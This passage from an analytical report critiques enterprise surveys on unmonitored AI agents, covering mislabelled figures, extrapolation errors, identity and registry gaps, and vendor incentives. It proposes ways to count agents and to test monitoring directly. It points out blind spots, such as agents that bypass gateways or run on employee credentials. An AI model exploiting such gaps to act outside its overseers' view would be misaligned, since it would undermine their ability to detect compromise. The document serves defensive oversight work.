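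The unmonitored share was probably 53%. CSO Online's article gives details that the press release leaves out, such as the average number of agents per firm, so its reporter seems to have had more of the results. Gravitee's later surveys also report the share of agents that firms do monitor. The most likely explanation is that Gravitee asked about monitored agents in December too, and somebody mislabelled the answer when writing the press release.

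If so, the March press release has the same mistake. It lists the "unmonitored" share of agents in five industries: 50.10% in manufacturing, 49.03% in telecommunications, 47.21% in financial services, 45.98% in travel and transport and 42.41% in healthcare. Their simple average is 46.9%, so they almost certainly come from the same answers as the 47.1%. With these industry figures, the overall unmonitored share could not be 53% unless firms outside the five did much worse. Correcting the labels would reverse the ranking. Manufacturing and telecommunications, which Gravitee singled out for their blind spots, would be the best monitored of the five, and healthcare would be the worst, with about 58% of its agents unmonitored.

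The two figures could both be right if monitoring and security were separate questions. Suppose firms both monitor and secure 47% of their agents, and do only one of the two for another 6%. Then the remaining 47% have neither protection, and 53% lack at least one. But the two 47% shares would match only by coincidence, and Gravitee's press releases don't mention separate questions.

On either reading, firms said that about half of their agents lacked oversight.

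### From 750 answers to 3 million agents

Gravitee did not count 3 million agents. CSO Online explains that it multiplied the average number of agents per firm, 36.9, by government estimates of the number of firms with at least 250 employees, which are 77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK:

36.9 × 85,250 ≈ 3.1 million

If 47% of these agents were unmonitored, that would be about 1.48 million, and if 53% were, about 1.67 million. Gravitee's headline figure of 1.5 million fits 47%, but in the same press release Gravitee also writes "more than 1.5 million", which fits 53% better.

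These totals differ by about 190,000 agents, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Gravitee applied its average to every large firm in both countries, but Intelligibberish describes the sample as organisations that were actively deploying agents. If the sample left out firms without agents, the total is too high. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing, found in *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) that 40% of organisations had agents in production. If the average of 36.9 applied only to 40% of large firms, the total would be about 1.26 million agents. The correction may be smaller because, according to Quinn, 19% of Gravitee's respondents were still planning their agents.

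Gravitee also seems to have averaged the unmonitored share across firms without accounting for how many agents each has, which could skew its estimate. Suppose one firm has 10 agents and monitors none of them, while another has 190 and monitors them all. The average unmonitored share is 50%, which would imply that 100 of their 200 agents are unmonitored, when only 10 are. The estimate could instead be too low if the firms with the most agents monitor the smallest share of them.

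In June 2026, Gravitee announced a much larger total. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* that respondents reported 7,239,650 agents. With 750 respondents, that would be nearly 10,000 agents each. The total is more plausible as another extrapolation from survey averages, which can't be accurate to the nearest ten agents. Divided by the same 85,250 firms, it comes to about 85 agents per firm, more than twice the December average.

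Gravitee also said that 2,445,553 of these agents, about a third, were fully autonomous, meaning they could act without a person's approval. Mitchell's headline describes them as unsupervised, but a company can still log and investigate calls that nobody approved in advance.

The latest survey is Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), for which Opinion Matters questioned 900 technology leaders in October 2026. They reported monitoring and securing 57% of their agents, up from 56% in April. If the remaining 44% in April applied to the 7.2 million agents announced in June, about 3.2 million lacked full oversight. That is roughly twice the December total, even though the unmonitored share had fallen. Firms may be monitoring a slightly larger share of their agents while the number of unmonitored agents grows, but these totals are too rough to prove it.

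Small changes to a survey can also create misleading trends. In December 2025, 88% of respondents said their firm had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. In October 2026, only 52% reported one. Incidents probably didn't fall that much while the number of agents was growing. The October survey added the public sector, and its announcement refers to incidents firms have had but doesn't mention suspected ones.

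Gravitee benefits commercially from a high figure. In April, Gravitee (2026) used the 47% in the launch announcement for its AI Gateway, a product that monitors what agents send to models and tools. This doesn't make the answers false, and an outside company collected them. But Gravitee chose what to publicise, and a company that sells monitoring has little reason to publicise findings that agents are already well monitored.

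### How many agents have their own identity

Shadow AI Watch and Quinn also describe Gravitee's first results on identity. According to Shadow AI Watch, only 21.9% of teams treated their agents as independent entities with their own identities, and 45.6% relied on shared API keys when agents authenticated to one another. Agents that share a key also share a record, which affects whether a company could single out a compromised one.

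However, 45.6% isn't the share of firms whose agents all use one key. Quinn lists API keys at 46%, generic tokens at 44% and mutual TLS at around 18%, which total more than 100%, so some firms must use several methods. Also, the question was about connections between agents, which may work differently from an agent's connection to its tools.

Other surveys differ widely on how many organisations give each agent its own identity. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm EMA for Cequence Security, which sells API security. Of those surveyed, 54.5% said their organisation required and enforced a unique identity for every agent, 32.2% said it had this rule but didn't enforce it consistently, and 3% said agents shared or inherited credentials. In Gravitee's October survey, only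 17% gave each agent its own identity. Pogorelec's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports a figure of about a third, from a survey of nearly 9,000 people by Postman, which makes software for developing APIs.

The gap is too wide to be due to chance. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for the Cequence result and 2.5 for Gravitee's. The gap must come mainly from differences in who answered and how they understood the question. A security leader may describe the company's policy, while an engineer at the same company may think of the service account that several agents share.

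These results don't show how many agents have a separate identity for each running copy, which behavioural monitoring needs. A company that runs 50 copies of an agent under one shared account could still say that its agents have unique identities. A survey would have to ask explicitly whether each copy has its own.

Akeyless' *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* reports a survey of 400 IT and security leaders that the company, which manages credentials, ran with MRA Research. All of their organisations used some long-lasting credentials for agents, such as API keys or service accounts, and only 45% used any short-lived ones. Only 44% knew where all their agents' credentials were stored, so the rest might struggle to revoke every credential that a compromised agent could use.

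### Agents that companies don't know about

A company can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write its questions.

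The 82% figure is the share of enterprises that discovered agents they hadn't known about. The announcement's headline presents it as the share with unknown agents in their systems, but an agent is no longer unknown once it has been discovered. A company that searches thoroughly is more likely to find such agents than one that never looks, so a "yes" may be a sign of better security. The 18% that found none could include some of the companies that know least about the agents in their systems.

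In the same survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, and 82% had discovered an unknown one. At least half of all respondents must therefore fall into both groups. The Cloud Security Alliance treats these answers as contradictory. Some respondents may have become confident because they had just finished a search, but 41% kept finding more agents, which suggests that such confidence is often premature.

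The Cloud Security Alliance had asked about lists of agents a few months earlier, in a survey that Strata Identity, another seller of identity software, paid for and helped design. The survey received 285 responses in September and October 2025, and only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Another 32% had a registry that didn't update in real time, so more than half had some kind of list. A further 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. A list updated weekly could identify the owner of the invoice tracker, but it would miss an instance that ran for ten minutes.

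Some of the organisations without a registry may have had no agents to register, since only 40% had agents in production. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments, which is more worrying for investigators. In a third survey, with 228 respondents and funding from the identity company Aembit, the Cloud Security Alliance found that more than two thirds of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

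Surveys from later in 2026 found similar gaps. In the Cequence survey, 47% of respondents couldn't reliably list all their agents. For *Global CISO Insights 2026*, the large identity company Okta and a research firm surveyed 306 heads of security and similar executives in six countries, with results finalised in June. Only 47% agreed that they were confident they could identify every agent, and under 30% strongly agreed. Pogorelec reports that under a quarter of Postman's respondents listed or monitored their agents, but also that only a quarter of companies ran agents on APIs, so some of the others may have had no agents to monitor.

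Respondents to Akeyless's survey estimated that it would take an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent and almost another week to contain it. Instance 17 would make 112 extra reads in 14 hours, at 8 an hour. The real detection time is probably longer, because people can base their estimates only on compromises they found.

### Why the percentages can't be averaged

The surveys measure different things, and some count agents while others count organisations or the people who answered.

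| Survey | Respondents | Result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, December 2025 | 750 | 47% or 53% unmonitored | Agents, as an average across firms |
| Gravitee, October 2026 | 900 | 57% monitored and secured | Agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 | 82% discovered unknown agents | Organisations |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | 285 | 21% keep a real-time registry | Organisations |
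| SecureWorld, on the Cequence survey | 202 | 47% can't reliably list their agents | Organisations |
| Okta | 306 | 47% feel able to identify all agents | Security executives |

The 82% counts every company that discovered an agent it had missed, including one that already knew about 999 of its 1,000 agents. It can't be meaningfully averaged with Gravitee's 53%, which is a share of agents, not companies. In a 2025 Microsoft survey, 29% of employees said they used unapproved agents for work. This doesn't give the share of agents that are unapproved, because many employees may use the same agent and one employee may run several.

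The 47% figure is especially easy to misuse. It is Gravitee's share of agents with or without monitoring, the share of Cequence's respondents who can't list their agents, and the share of Okta's who feel they can identify theirs. Microsoft also reports that 47% of organisations are introducing security controls specific to generative AI. The matching numbers are a coincidence, but an article that cites all four may seem to show strong agreement.

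Survey results can differ sharply even for the same ability. In Gravitee's October survey, only 6% of organisations said they could revoke a misbehaving agent's access within an hour, while in Okta's, 26% said they could do it within minutes. One in eight organisations in Gravitee's survey said they could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. In Cequence's, 46% of respondents said they couldn't easily produce a complete record of an agent's past 30 days, which suggests that about half thought they could. These figures are self-reported, and probably few respondents had tested their abilities before answering.

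The survey sponsors all sell remedies for the problems they asked about, which may have made the questions and headlines more alarming. Respondents have an incentive to understate those problems, since reporting an unmonitored agent may mean admitting a failure in their own work. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited each agent's access to what its task required.

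Every survey found a substantial group of companies that lacked at least one of a full list of their agents, a separate identity for each agent, or a complete record of each agent's actions. Incomplete oversight is therefore a common problem, but the surveys don't establish that half of all agents run unmonitored, and they give no estimate of how many agents have been compromised.

### What agent products offer

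The 2025 AI Agent Index examines products instead of surveying their customers. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 systems, including how users can monitor and stop them. They used public documents and correspondence with developers, and explored some products through accounts and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved.

Researchers found no usage monitoring for 12 of the 30 products, or only a notice when a user reached the usage limit. That notice helps a customer manage costs, but it wouldn't reveal an agent sending invoices to an attacker. Ten products provided detailed records of the agent's actions and visible reasoning. Another six summarised the reasoning but gave no detailed record of tool calls, and such a summary would be much less useful for building a baseline.

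The 13 products for automating business tasks matter most to companies like the invoice company, because these agents often run without a person involved. For many of these products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether customers could monitor an individual run. Some products also gave customers no way to stop one agent without stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment.

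The 12 products are 40% of the 30 in the Index, but the share of agents that run without monitoring could be higher or lower. The Index counts each product once, whether it has a thousand customers or a million. A customer can also add monitoring to a product that has none, for example by sending its tool calls through a gateway, or fail to use the monitoring it has paid for.

Some of the 12 products may have had monitoring that their developers didn't document. Staufer and colleagues distinguish between confirming that a feature is absent and finding no information about it. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four gave substantive comments. The Index describes the products as of December 31, 2025, and many have probably changed since.

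The Index contains higher figures, but they concern safety testing. For example, 25 of the 30 products disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Neither number measures the share of agents without monitoring.

### What a direct count would need

Telemetry, the data that software automatically collects about its own use, avoids some of the problems with surveys. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes data from customers of Nudge Security, which sells software for finding the AI tools that employees use. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median was seven agents, and about 44% had more than ten.

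This doesn't necessarily contradict Gravitee's average of 36.9. Five companies with 3, 5, 7, 20 and 150 agents would have a median of 7 and an average of 37, because the company with 150 agents raises the average but not the median. The samples also differ, since Gravitee surveyed firms with at least 250 employees, while Nudge Security could observe only its own customers, who had already bought a tool for finding such software.

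Nudge Security's data also show why agents are hard to find. Employees often build them inside a sales database or project tracker. An agent built this way may run on its creator's access, in which case the log shows the employee's name. It doesn't run on a company computer, and its data may travel directly between cloud services without passing through the company's gateway. More than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two platforms, so a security team would have to check a separate list for each.

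The telemetry measures how many agents exist, but not how many anyone monitors. To count unmonitored agents, a survey would first have to define what counts as one agent. The invoice company has one agent definition and 50 instances, and it starts 200 sessions an hour. A survey could reasonably record any of these numbers. Counting definitions would show how many kinds of agent a company has to review, while counting instances would show how many running copies it has to tell apart.

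The researchers would then need a random sample of companies, including those that have never bought a security product, and at least two independent ways to find agents in each. Two lists also make it possible to estimate how many agents are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see all at once:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

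Suppose a company's gateway log lists 60 agents, its bills from model providers show 50, and 30 appear in both. The log includes 30 of the 50 agents in the bills, or 60%, so its 60 agents are probably about 60% of the total, which would be about 100. The log and the bills together include 80 agents, which leaves about 20 that appear in neither.

The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an agent more or less likely to appear on the other. Agents inside a sales database break this assumption, because they may bypass the gateway and use the database provider's account with a model company. They would then be missing from both lists, and the estimate would be too low. A third list, from the administration pages of the platforms employees use, would include many of them.

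Finally, the researchers would have to test the monitoring instead of asking about it. They could have 100 randomly chosen agents each make a harmless but unusual test call, then check whether the security team's log records each call under the right instance and whether anybody responds. If 40 calls went unrecorded, about 40% of the company's agents would lack adequate logging, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the log recorded the other 60 but nobody responded, the company could use the log to investigate an attack afterwards but would have no working way to notice one.
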